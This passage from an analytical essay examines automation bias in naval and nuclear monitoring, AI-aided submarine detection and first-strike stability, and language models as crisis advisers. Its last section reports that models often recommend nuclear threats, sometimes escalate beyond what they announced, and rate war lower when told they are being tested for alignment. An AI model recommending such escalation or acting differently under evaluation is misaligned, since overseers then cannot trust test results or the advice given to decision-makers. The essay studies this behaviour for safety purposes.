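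Sixteen teams of six novices took part, each for a nine-hour day, along with one team of six submariners. The shared displays gave the teams better situation awareness and a more accurate plot with less effort. A second study, with 16 teams of five novices and a heavier load, again found better situation awareness but did not reproduce all the gains in team performance. The displays differed between the two studies, so it is hard to tell which features helped.

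Sharing information between displays looks like a safer improvement than automating decisions, but it may have a drawback. Michailovs and colleagues point out that operators who must ask for information exchange it aloud, which can alert everyone in the room to a ship of interest or to conflicting evidence. If shared displays replace this talk, a sonar operator's doubt might never reach the commanding officer.

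### West Point cadets and the public

Most of this research uses civilians, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared future American army officers with other young people. They tested both groups for automation bias and for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets invited at the US Military Academy at West Point took the test. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Both groups had to use the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds and then ten timed ones, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each decision.

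After most decisions, participants received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and the source either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice because their team supposedly could not be reached.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could check the algorithm's advice against a guide:

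| | Comparison group | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on its advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not follow correct advice, as coded | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score and experience with AI. The 95% ranges are 15.0 to 21.3% for the comparison group and 4.4 to 12.1% for the cadets. The ranges do not overlap, so the difference is probably real, although it is based on only 20 errors by cadets.

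Factors other than military training could explain the difference. The comparison group did barely better than chance in practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for this, but only using results from five practice rounds. The two surveys were also three years apart. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by 2025 a typical student had probably seen a chatbot make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding had changed little, but this is hard to accept for university students.

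The finding on algorithm aversion is weaker. The paper states that it counts only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but this seems inconsistent with its totals. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes about 519 easier rounds with advice across the whole group. The paper analyses 516, nearly all of them, although the advice must have agreed with the cadet's first answer in some. If about half the advice was correct, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes many cadets who were already right, received matching advice and kept their answer. The researchers also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The study does not establish that people reject good advice more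 often than they accept bad advice.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers regard this as well-judged trust, which it would be in real life if the testing was good. In the experiment, however, the advice was equally likely to be right either way, so the cadets were responding to a label. An officer with the same sensible habit would put too much trust in a nuclear warning tool that had passed many tests but never been used in a real crisis.

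The experiment also measured only commission errors. Participants always gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so the software's failure to flag an aircraft could not cause anyone to miss it. An older experiment suggests that the cadets' advantage might not extend to omission errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

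### Professionals and algorithm aversion

Surveys of American officers and cadets by Paul Lushenko and colleagues suggest that many trust AI in principle but are cautious about how the military should use and supervise it. However, attitudes do not reliably predict behaviour under pressure, and professional experience only partly protects against following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

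Trusting an automated system too little can also lead to deaths. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a case of a crew rejecting correct information from its combat system. The navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while officers in the control room believed it was descending towards them. But some of them may have misread or misheard the information under stress rather than distrusted the system.

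Algorithm aversion could also undermine crisis stability. Training that only teaches people to doubt machines would make leaders more likely to reject a correct report that conditions are normal and keep fearing an attack.

### Handing work back to the operator

Monitoring improves when people periodically do the work themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the same type of flight simulation and returned the engine task to the volunteers for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. When the software took over again, the volunteers caught significantly more of its failures than before. Returning the task only to people who had been monitoring badly also improved their monitoring.

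In Chen's submarine experiments, software that switched on and off with the workload brought no benefit. This seems to contradict the 1996 result, but Chen's software took over at busy times to relieve the operator, while the 1996 experiment gave work back to renew attention. Loft (2018), in *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management*, concludes that changes in automation are more likely to help if they are based on measurements, such as workload, that predict the operator's subsequent performance.

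*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a design that reduces automation when a controller's vigilance falls, so that the controller must resolve conflicts by hand. The system also uses an eye-tracker to highlight any aircraft that the controller has not looked at in the time it takes to fly 1.5 nautical miles. An airliner at 450 knots covers that distance in 12 seconds, and a merchant ship at 15 knots covers it in six minutes. A similar reminder on a submarine's plot would help the crew notice contacts that everyone assumes somebody else is watching.

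Navies could easily apply the simpler version by having operators work without the software's labels for part of each watch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. Deliberately varying the software's reliability would still be a bad way to reduce these errors, because crews need it to be accurate.

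### Inserted test events

Another remedy is to add artificial events so that people encounter targets more often. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. They succeeded with a short burst of practice that included many targets and immediate feedback, after which people stayed alert through a period with few targets. Airport X-ray systems use a related method, inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags.

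On a submarine, software could add a recorded contact to the live sonar display as a test. Suppose an important contact appears on one watch in 1,000 and the software adds a test contact on one watch in ten. Operators would get regular practice, but test contacts would outnumber important real ones by 100 to 1. Operators who dismissed every such contact as a test would be right 99% of the time. They should therefore have to report each contact before learning whether it was real.

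The same method is more dangerous in nuclear command, where test data in the live system caused the false alarm of November 1979. If a test event reached another command post before anyone removed it, an exercise meant to improve vigilance could start an alert. Tests of warning staff should use separate equipment, even though staff who know they are in a simulator will be more alert than usual.

### Showing the system's uncertainty

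Tatasciore and Loft tested whether people could judge automated advice better if they were shown the reasoning behind it or the software's confidence level for each recommendation. Participants chose uninhabited vehicles for missions. Explanations helped them accept good advice and reject bad advice, but confidence information brought no overall benefit.

Participants did use the confidence information. When confidence was lower, they took longer and rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice. For example, if 70 of 100 low-confidence recommendations were right, and the display made people reject an extra tenth of both the right and the wrong ones, they would avoid three errors and make seven new ones. This would reduce overall harm only if following wrong advice did more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as much harm as rejecting right advice. In collision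 avoidance it usually does, because an unnecessary dive does little harm.

Most of these displays indicate how far to trust a recommendation, but a report that conditions are normal often contains no recommendation. A system may also report nothing unusual because it was not designed or trained for the situation it is in. Any confidence score it displayed would then be based on the same data that led to the error. Raw evidence, such as the age of the last measurement, is less vulnerable to this problem.

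### A second observer

Adding a second person does not help much if both people look at the same machine output. In the 2000 experiment by Skitka's group, pairs of participants were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid had not announced and to follow wrong advice. The senior officers in the ferry incident also shared one range estimate.

A second observer who has not seen the machine's answer should do better, because the machine cannot influence their judgement. Many European breast-screening programmes follow this principle by having two radiologists read each scan, often without seeing each other's opinion. Committing to an answer before seeing the machine's is a weaker safeguard. Everyone in the West Point experiment did this, and some still switched when the algorithm was wrong.

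A submarine could not easily double its sonar watch for months, but a partial check would catch lasting changes. Suppose one operator in each six-hour watch searches the raw sound for half an hour with the software's labels hidden, and has a 50% chance of finding a contact the software has missed. If the searches are independent, the chance that all four in a day miss a contact present throughout is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The operator also needs the authority to have a disagreement investigated, because the software's output and most of the team's judgments will usually give the commanding officer reason to reject the operator's finding.

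### From the laboratory to a patrol

Failures in these experiments are far more common than crises at sea. In the 1993 flight simulation, even the more reliable software missed about two faults every ten minutes. At that rate, it would miss more than 62,000 during a 217-day patrol like HMS Vengeance's. The single late failure in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* is more realistic, but it still came within one session. If people continue to miss a larger share of targets as targets get rarer, laboratory results understate the danger.

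Other differences suggest that submarine crews would do better than the people in these experiments. A submarine crew trains for years, knows the consequences of a mistake, and has colleagues watching other instruments. Students lose nothing by missing a simulated ship, and the West Point cadets received only a tiny course bonus for taking part. Some studies have recruited specialists. *The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance* included expert track managers, and the Australian control-room study included one team of six submariners, which is too few to show how crews differ from novices. Merchant seafarers in simulator tests had difficulty recognising and diagnosing faults in automated systems, so seagoing experience alone is not enough to ensure good monitoring.

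No ethical experiment can make people believe that a nuclear war may be about to start. That fear might make a crew check a quiet screen more carefully, or notice only what they already expect, as the officers on the Vincennes seem to have done. The participants also did not face an adversary who had studied the software and was trying to keep its reports normal.

Navies could test the effect of long, uneventful duty much better than universities can. One crew could spend several weeks in a shore simulator using accurate software, with one unannounced change near the end, while a second crew did the same work without the software. No navy has published results from such a trial.

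## Machine-aided search for submarines

Software that helps a submarine crew track nearby ships can also help an adversary search for that submarine. Missile submarines make a crisis safer because nobody expects to find them all, so a search tool that changes this expectation can make a crisis more dangerous even if it works badly. The searching side may overestimate how many submarines it has found, and a crew may wrongly believe it is not being followed.

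### How a machine-aided search would work

Navies look for submarines mainly by listening. They fix underwater microphones to the seabed, tow them behind ships, drop them from aircraft and, increasingly, mount them on uncrewed vehicles. China is building a network that combines seabed sensors, underwater drones, surveillance ships and patrol aircraft. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how a navy could place sensors in advance at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to detect missile submarines passing through.

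Machine-learning software trained on recordings might pick a fainter engine tone out of the background noise, or connect weak signals from distant sensors that a person would examine separately. It might also predict where a submarine will go next and send drones there. An article from City St George's, University of London, compares this move from detection to prediction with meteorology's move from observing the weather to forecasting it.

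Simple physics gives an idea of what better listening is worth. If sound spreads out equally in all directions, it weakens with the square of the distance, so the greatest range at which a sensor can detect a submarine is proportional to:

√(*S* / *M*)

Here *S* is the power of the sound the submarine makes and *M* is the weakest sound that the sensor and its software can distinguish from the background. Software that halved *M* would extend the range by 41% and double the area each sensor covers.

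Covering 1,000,000 square kilometres with acoustic sensors that can detect a submarine 2 km away would take about 80,000 of them, ignoring overlaps. Halving *M* would cut the number to about 40,000, which is a useful gain but from a low starting point. To manage with about 800, a navy would need sensors with a range of 20 km, which would require a hundredfold reduction in *M*.

### What still hides a submarine

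Under the same formula, a navy that halves the noise its boats make cancels out software that halves *M*. Background noise raises *M*, so a commander can choose to hide in noisier waters.

Submarines may also be getting harder to detect by sonar as the oceans warm. In simulations from *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), warmer water shortened the range at which sonar could detect them in most of the areas studied.

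False alarms also limit the usefulness of a sensitive search tool. Suppose a navy divides 1,000,000 square kilometres into 10,000 squares, one of which contains a submarine. Its software detects the submarine 90% of the time and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 empty squares. Each full search then produces about ten false alarms, and each alarm has only an 8% chance of being the submarine. Software with a tenth as many false alarms would raise that chance to 47%. If the navy operating the submarine then deployed four decoys that sounded just like it, the chance would fall to 16%.

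Finding a submarine once is also not enough to sink it, because it keeps moving. A boat travelling at 9 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 250 square kilometres after one hour and about 9,200 after six. Horowitz makes a similar point about mobile missile launchers on land, which can move while the attacker is passing on their position and sending weapons.

A drone that followed the submarine would solve this problem if it could keep up and report back, but both are hard. The power needed to push a drone through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so doubling its speed drains the battery about eight times as fast. To report, the drone must surface and risk losing the submarine, or pass its data to an underwater station. In *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, Baker (2024) expects drones to use both methods eventually, but calls real-time transmission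 from deep water a distant aspiration.

### The "transparent ocean" dispute

For more than a decade, some analysts have predicted that technology will make the oceans "transparent", leaving submarines unable to hide. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) reports that Bryan Clark, a former submariner, expected low-frequency sonar, flashing LEDs and powerful computers to make submarines much easier to detect. City St George's suggests that transparency could arrive by the 2030s. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, looked ahead to the 2050s, when submarines now under construction will still be in service, and concluded that avoiding detection may become impossible. Baker also thinks drones will eventually be able to track American missile submarines. She argues that drones are cheap and easy to replace, so their designers can respond to new countermeasures faster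 than submarine builders can.

Cote (2019) traces periods of fear, or hope, that the oceans would become transparent back through the Cold War, and considers the current fears as unfounded as the earlier ones, "at least from a US perspective". That qualification matters because the US Navy did track many Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own.

The most detailed recent case against transparency comes from Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, who finds it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades. Sanchez, in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, goes through the candidates:

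| Technology | Verdict on finding missile submarines |
|---|---|
| Quantum sensors | Do not address what limits detection today |
| Advanced acoustic sensors | Do not address what limits detection today |
| Sensors in space | Would need implausibly large advances |
| Lasers (lidar) | Would need implausibly large advances |
| AI applied to passive sonar | The most promising, but a gradual improvement |

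The range of magnetic sensors, one use of quantum technology, is difficult to extend. A submarine's magnetic disturbance fades with the cube of the distance, so a sensor eight times as sensitive would only double the detection range, and natural variations in the Earth's magnetic field would limit even that gain.

New technology can also protect submarines. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect that some of the technologies that could expose nuclear forces will also offer new ways to deceive an adversary. Stefanick (2025) argues that protective measures will very probably improve faster than the threats, keeping missile submarines reliable for at least 20 years. A navy can use the same sensors and software to learn what its own boats sound like and to find the drones looking for them.

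Sanchez and Stefanick have the stronger argument about large fleets of quiet submarines, because software cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor. Their argument is weaker for other fleets, because Sanchez's reassurance applies to forces that can survive an attack now, and noisy submarines or those that must pass through a narrow strait may not qualify. Horowitz doubts that drones will make the oceans transparent enough to threaten submarines. He thinks that even watching the chokepoints that British and Chinese submarines use would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI, but he accepts that the danger would grow if all these technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

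### What a claimed gain was tested on

Newspapers regularly report breakthroughs in submarine detection. The Guardian notes that most of these claims come from China and that much of what they describe is speculative. Western claims should also be treated with caution. Task Force Ocean, an American programme that Horowitz cites, aimed to train software to track better than people, but that goal is not evidence that the software can do so.

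How much a claimed gain means depends on the test behind it:

| Test | What success establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated ocean and sounds | The method can work in principle | Whether real noise defeats it |
| Recordings of real vessels | The software can sort sounds like those | How it handles quieter or unfamiliar vessels |
| Sea trial against a friendly submarine | The equipment works in that place and season | Whether it can search a whole ocean for a boat that is hiding |
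| Operation against a foreign missile submarine | The system works in use | Whether it would find the next boat, or all of them at once |

Sanchez bases the verdict on AI results reported in the unclassified literature, so it cannot rule out a secret advance. Public claims are a poor guide to whether a navy can find its rival's submarines. A navy that could would have strong reason to keep quiet, because the rival would change its methods if it knew, and a navy that could not might gain by pretending.

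### Eight submarines at 95%

A small error in a search tool's estimated accuracy can greatly change the chance that a plan to destroy a whole fleet will succeed. Suppose an attacker wants to locate all eight of a rival's submarines at sea, about the number the United States has on patrol at any time. If the attacker estimates that the tool has a 95% chance of locating each one, the estimated chance of locating all eight is 0.95⁸, or 66%. If the true figure for each submarine is 80%, the chance of locating all eight is 0.8⁸, or 17%.

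| Submarines at sea | All located, at 95% each | All located, at 80% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 4 | 81% | 41% |
| 8 | 66% | 17% |

With an 80% chance of locating each submarine, an average of 1.6 would escape. If each carried 20 missiles, like an Ohio-class boat, about 32 missiles would be left to fire back. These figures also count every located submarine as destroyed. If the attacker sank only 90% of the submarines it located, its chance of destroying all eight would be 29% even with the better tool.

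The calculation assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely at sea, where weather, water temperature and the tool's blind spots affect many searches at once. Suppose the tool locates each boat 95% of the time in good conditions, which hold on three days out of four, and 35% of the time otherwise. Its average success rate is still 80%, but the chance of locating all eight boats rises from 17% to about 50%. An attacker who could not tell good conditions from bad would have a one-in-four chance of acting on a day when the tool would miss about five boats on average.

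Even an honest test could make a tool that succeeds 80% of the time look like one that succeeds 95% of the time. If a navy tried the 80% tool 20 times against its own submarines, there would be about a 7% chance of at least 19 successes. A more likely source of error is that the tool would do well against boats whose sounds its designers had recorded and less well against foreign ones. Feedback at sea is also biased, because the navy knows about the submarines it finds but may never learn about those it missed.

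### How belief changes the incentive to strike first

Glenn Kent and David Thaler's *First-Strike Stability* (RAND, 1989) defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first. Because this definition depends on perceptions, a mistaken belief that submarines are vulnerable can weaken stability.

A simple index can put this idea into numbers. For each side, it divides the harm the side expects if it strikes first by the harm it expects if it is struck first, then multiplies the two results:

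index = (*F*ₐ / *W*ₐ) × (*F*ᵦ / *W*ᵦ)

*F* is the expected harm from striking first, *W* is the harm from waiting and being struck, and the small letters stand for sides A and B. An index of 1 means neither side gains by striking first. The closer the index is to 0, the greater the temptation for at least one side to strike first.

In the earlier example of two hostile states, A suffered a harm of 10 if B struck first and 1 if A's own first strike succeeded. Suppose that A must now destroy eight of B's submarines and that even one survivor would inflict the full harm of 10. A then expects a harm of about 4 from striking first if its chance of success is 66%, and about 8.5 if that chance is 17%.

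| What the two sides believe | A's ratio | B's ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can find the other's submarines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A can locate each of B's with 80% probability | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| A can locate each of B's with 95% probability | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Each can locate the other's with 95% probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

A's ratio is also the estimated chance of an attack by B above which striking first looks less harmful to A than waiting. That threshold is 40% if A believes the 95% figure, but it would be 85% if A knew the true figure was 80%. A false belief that it can disarm B could therefore lead A to start a war over a perceived risk that it would otherwise have tolerated.

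An index of 0.40 could mean that one side is strongly tempted or that both are moderately tempted. The index also assumes that one surviving submarine would do as much harm as eight. If A's leaders thought they could endure the missiles from one boat, they would need to destroy only seven of the eight. With a 95% chance of destroying each boat, their chance of destroying at least seven is 94%. With an 80% chance for each, it is 50%.

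Missile defences could encourage the same hope. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that nationwide missile defences generally erode first-strike stability when one superpower deploys them in competition with the other's missiles.

Smaller arsenals do not necessarily improve stability. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, concluded that the types of weapon and how they are deployed matter more to stability than the total number, and that simply cutting American and Soviet forces might reduce it. In the example, halving B's submarines at sea from eight to four would likewise raise A's hoped-for chance of finding them all from 66% to 81%. Britain and France are the most exposed because they normally keep only one boat each at sea, whether the search tool works or its owner only believes it does.

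### Knowing whether anyone is following

A missile submarine's crew checks for followers mainly by listening. The commander can turn the boat to listen in the blind area behind it, or change speed and course to see whether a contact does the same. Another submarine or a patrol aircraft from the same navy can also listen as the boat passes, though arranging this makes the boat's movements somewhat less secret.

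These methods work best against another submarine. Baker explains that passive sonar may miss a small, slow drone at long range against the background noise. Active sonar, which sends out a pulse and detects the echo, might find the drone but would reveal the submarine using it.

Software trained to detect submarines may report that nobody is following when the follower is of a type missing from its training data. Suppose a crew puts the chance of being followed at 10%, and its software misses a known type of follower 10% of the time. After a report of "no one following", the chance should fall to about 1%. But if half the likely followers are a new kind of drone, which the software misses 90% of the time, the chance is still about 5%, nearly five times what the crew believes.

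Headquarters could reduce this error by broadcasting what it knows about new trackers the adversary has put to sea, since that information does not depend on the boat's sonar. But headquarters' intelligence may be no better than the software, and a drone small enough for a submarine's sonar to miss may also have left port unseen.

### Each error in a crisis

A false sense of safety can be harmless for a while, because a government that trusts its submarines to survive has less reason to rush, even if an adversary is following one of them. It becomes dangerous if the adversary acts on what it knows, or if the government discovers the tracking during a crisis. For example, a drone might trail a submarine for three weeks before a crisis begins. If the crew first noticed the drone on the second day of the crisis, they could easily take it for preparation for an attack.

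A false belief that the submarines are exposed can be more dangerous, because people act on it. Shanahan expects a loss of confidence in retaliation to be even more dangerous if states also automate their decisions or launches. Baker describes "use it or lose it" pressure, in which leaders fire their missiles because they expect to lose them.

The index suggests that this pressure is less direct than it sounds. If B discovers that its submarines are exposed but still cannot find A's, B's ratio stays at 1, because A would retaliate in full whichever side fired first. Exposure does give A a reason to strike, and B's fear of that strike is dangerous mainly because of the precautions B might take, such as preparing to launch on warning, letting commanders fire without a further order, or attacking the drones and ships it thinks are tracking its boats. B would have more to gain from striking first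 if it could destroy much of A's arsenal.

Horowitz bases his argument on the same fear. He expects states that are confident in their second-strike forces to take fewer dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems, and more vulnerable states, such as North Korea or Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation. If he is right, search tools could increase nuclear risk even if they never found a submarine, because states that feared them might automate their own warning or launch systems too soon. He acknowledges that there is little evidence yet to test this. Russia fits the argument imperfectly, since it has about a dozen missile submarines and is still developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in such weapons partly to its conventional weakness.

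He also expects people to trust new military technology too much at first, then too little after it fails, and finally about the right amount as they gain experience. Navies may never reach the last stage with submarine search, because they can practise finding one submarine at a time but cannot rehearse finding an enemy's whole fleet within the same hour of a war. Leaders would have to judge whether the tool could do this without ever having seen it done.

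A government that suspects its submarines are exposed should first find out how many boats the evidence covers. One suspicious contact near one boat is a reason for that boat to move away quietly, and perhaps for headquarters to warn the others. It is little evidence that the rest of the fleet is exposed, unless the boats share a weakness, such as a fault that makes the whole class noisy. If only one boat is at sea, waiting is riskier.

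## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

Language models could influence a nuclear crisis by recommending actions or by summarising reports for decision-makers. Researchers have tested the recommendations in simulated crises. How readily the models recommend escalation depends heavily on the model and the test, and the same model often gives different advice when asked again. No published study appears to have tested whether a model detects that a situation labelled routine has changed.

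This research began in 2024 with two sets of wargames. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

### How often models recommend escalation

The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 are crises or conflicts. In each of these 76, the model advises a named nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

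The researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying the state and the wording. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the options every time, and collected about 380,000 answers. Experts disagree about the right answers, so the researchers counted only how often a model chose each option. The main measure is the share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

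That share ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Claude never chose nuclear use, and no other model chose it in more than 2% of its answers. Gemini had the highest share of answers with no escalation (58%) but also the highest share with nuclear use (1.9%), so a model can be cautious on average and still give a few extreme answers.

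Restraint in a crisis did not predict a model's answers on other nuclear questions. Gemini refused to cooperate on arms control in 69% of its answers. Nearly every answer from every model advised non-nuclear states against building a bomb.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found far more nuclear use. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose its real one, which could differ. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

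At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less forceful action, but a built-in accident rule that sometimes made actions more forceful than the player intended raised it to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's scale, where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out war, was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. If the result holds, a model that seems cautious in an unhurried test could give much more aggressive advice when a crisis leaves little time.

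The rules of the game probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. In Payne's game, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Neither side could win by reaching a settlement. The rates at which models used nuclear weapons in his game are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would recommend using them to a real government.

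Newer models seem to escalate more deliberately and less erratically than the models of 2024. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, which made it look trustworthy, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. However, the tests have also changed since 2024, and no study has run old and new models through the same nuclear scenarios.

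### Whether a model gives the same advice twice

Jensen and colleagues' five repeats give the best evidence on consistency. The table covers the crisis scenarios.

| Model | Prompts on which all five answers agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
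| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time it is asked a particular question. If two headquarters each ask once, there is a 32% chance that only one will receive that recommendation. Asking five times is safer, but there is still a 33% chance that none of the five answers will recommend a nuclear threat.

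Some of this variation comes from the test itself, because the researchers reshuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets a model vary its wording. A developer could make the model's answers more consistent, but they could still be wrong.

The advice also depends on which country the model is advising and how the crisis is described. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. This difference is not necessarily an error, since nuclear states have different doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. The share rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models.

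The language a model works in can change whether it recommends a nuclear launch. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country whose opponent could not retaliate. Under the rules a launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians. In a version where the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the English prompt but told the model to write out its reasoning, the rate was 93% for reasoning in English and 37% for reasoning in Japanese. Gemini's rate, however, rose from 53% in English to 100% in French and Portuguese. Five models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

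A model may also answer differently if the prompt mentions a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 their willingness to start a war in scenarios that did not mention nuclear weapons. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began "You are tested for alignment with human values", and all 20 models gave lower ratings. A government that tells a model it is being tested may therefore see more restraint than its staff will in daily use.

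### Whether a model notices that routine has ended

When a scenario already states that there is a crisis, asking a model which of five responses it recommends does not test whether it can recognize one. In 1973, for example, Israel's leaders needed someone to notice that an announced exercise had become preparation for war.

In two of Payne's games, a model used its opponent's record to forecast the opponent's next move and was wrong. In one, GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced over 18 turns. Gemini cited this record and forecast a conventional attack on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. In the other, Claude forecast another conventional operation after noting that its opponent had done exactly what it announced for five turns, but the opponent used a nuclear weapon.

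These errors resemble those of a monitor whose baseline has adjusted to recent events. In another example, Gemini warned that repeated bluffs might hide a real strike but forecast only a nuclear threat. Payne treats this as a failure to act on a danger the model had identified. That seems too harsh, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

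Payne chose these examples to illustrate a pattern, and the models in them were already in a simulated nuclear crisis. The examples therefore do not show how often a model would miss the end of a quiet period.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested models in conditions closer to real ones. They questioned models about 11 moments in the Middle East conflict between 27 February and 6 March 2026, giving them only the news available at each moment. The models revised their views, at first expecting rapid containment and later a longer conflict. But the researchers chose moments just after important events, and the news they supplied reported those events. They also cite an earlier study, EvolveCast, which found that models usually revise their forecasts too little when new evidence arrives.

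A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could give a model 30 daily reports on a foreign exercise, all labelled "annual exercise". In half of the runs, the reports would describe officers' families leaving the area on day 20. Researchers would count how often the model flagged the departure and how often it raised an alarm when nothing had changed. Repeating the test without the label would measure how much the label reduced the model's warnings.

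### How a fluent summary can hide a weak signal

A summary can also amount to a report that conditions are normal. Suppose a model condenses 40 reports on the same exercise into one paragraph. Thirty-eight describe ordinary training, one mentions blood supplies arriving at a field hospital, and one mentions families leaving. The previous week's summary described the exercise as routine, and two analysts disagree about whether it still is. The model might write that the annual exercise continued as planned, leaving out the blood supplies, the families' departure and the analysts' disagreement.

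That sentence would leave out the two unusual reports, repeat the earlier label and hide the analysts' disagreement. It would also read as smoothly as a summary of an uneventful week. No published experiment has tested this possibility on nuclear intelligence, but research on other subjects supports parts of the argument.

The best evidence that summaries lose important qualifications comes from finance. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models condense company filings to about 4% of their length. Other models then judged whether the company's prospects were good, neutral or bad. Judgements based on summaries produced by a simple request differed from those based on the full filing in 31.5% of cases. Rereading the full filing changed the judgement in only 7%.

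The summaries kept the main results but dropped many of the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. Such details made up 25% of the facts in the filings and 9% of those in the summaries. Restoring the missing details to summaries that had changed a reader's judgement brought back the original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16 to 19% when the same number of random or routine facts was added. The readers were models, so the effect on human officials could be larger or smaller.

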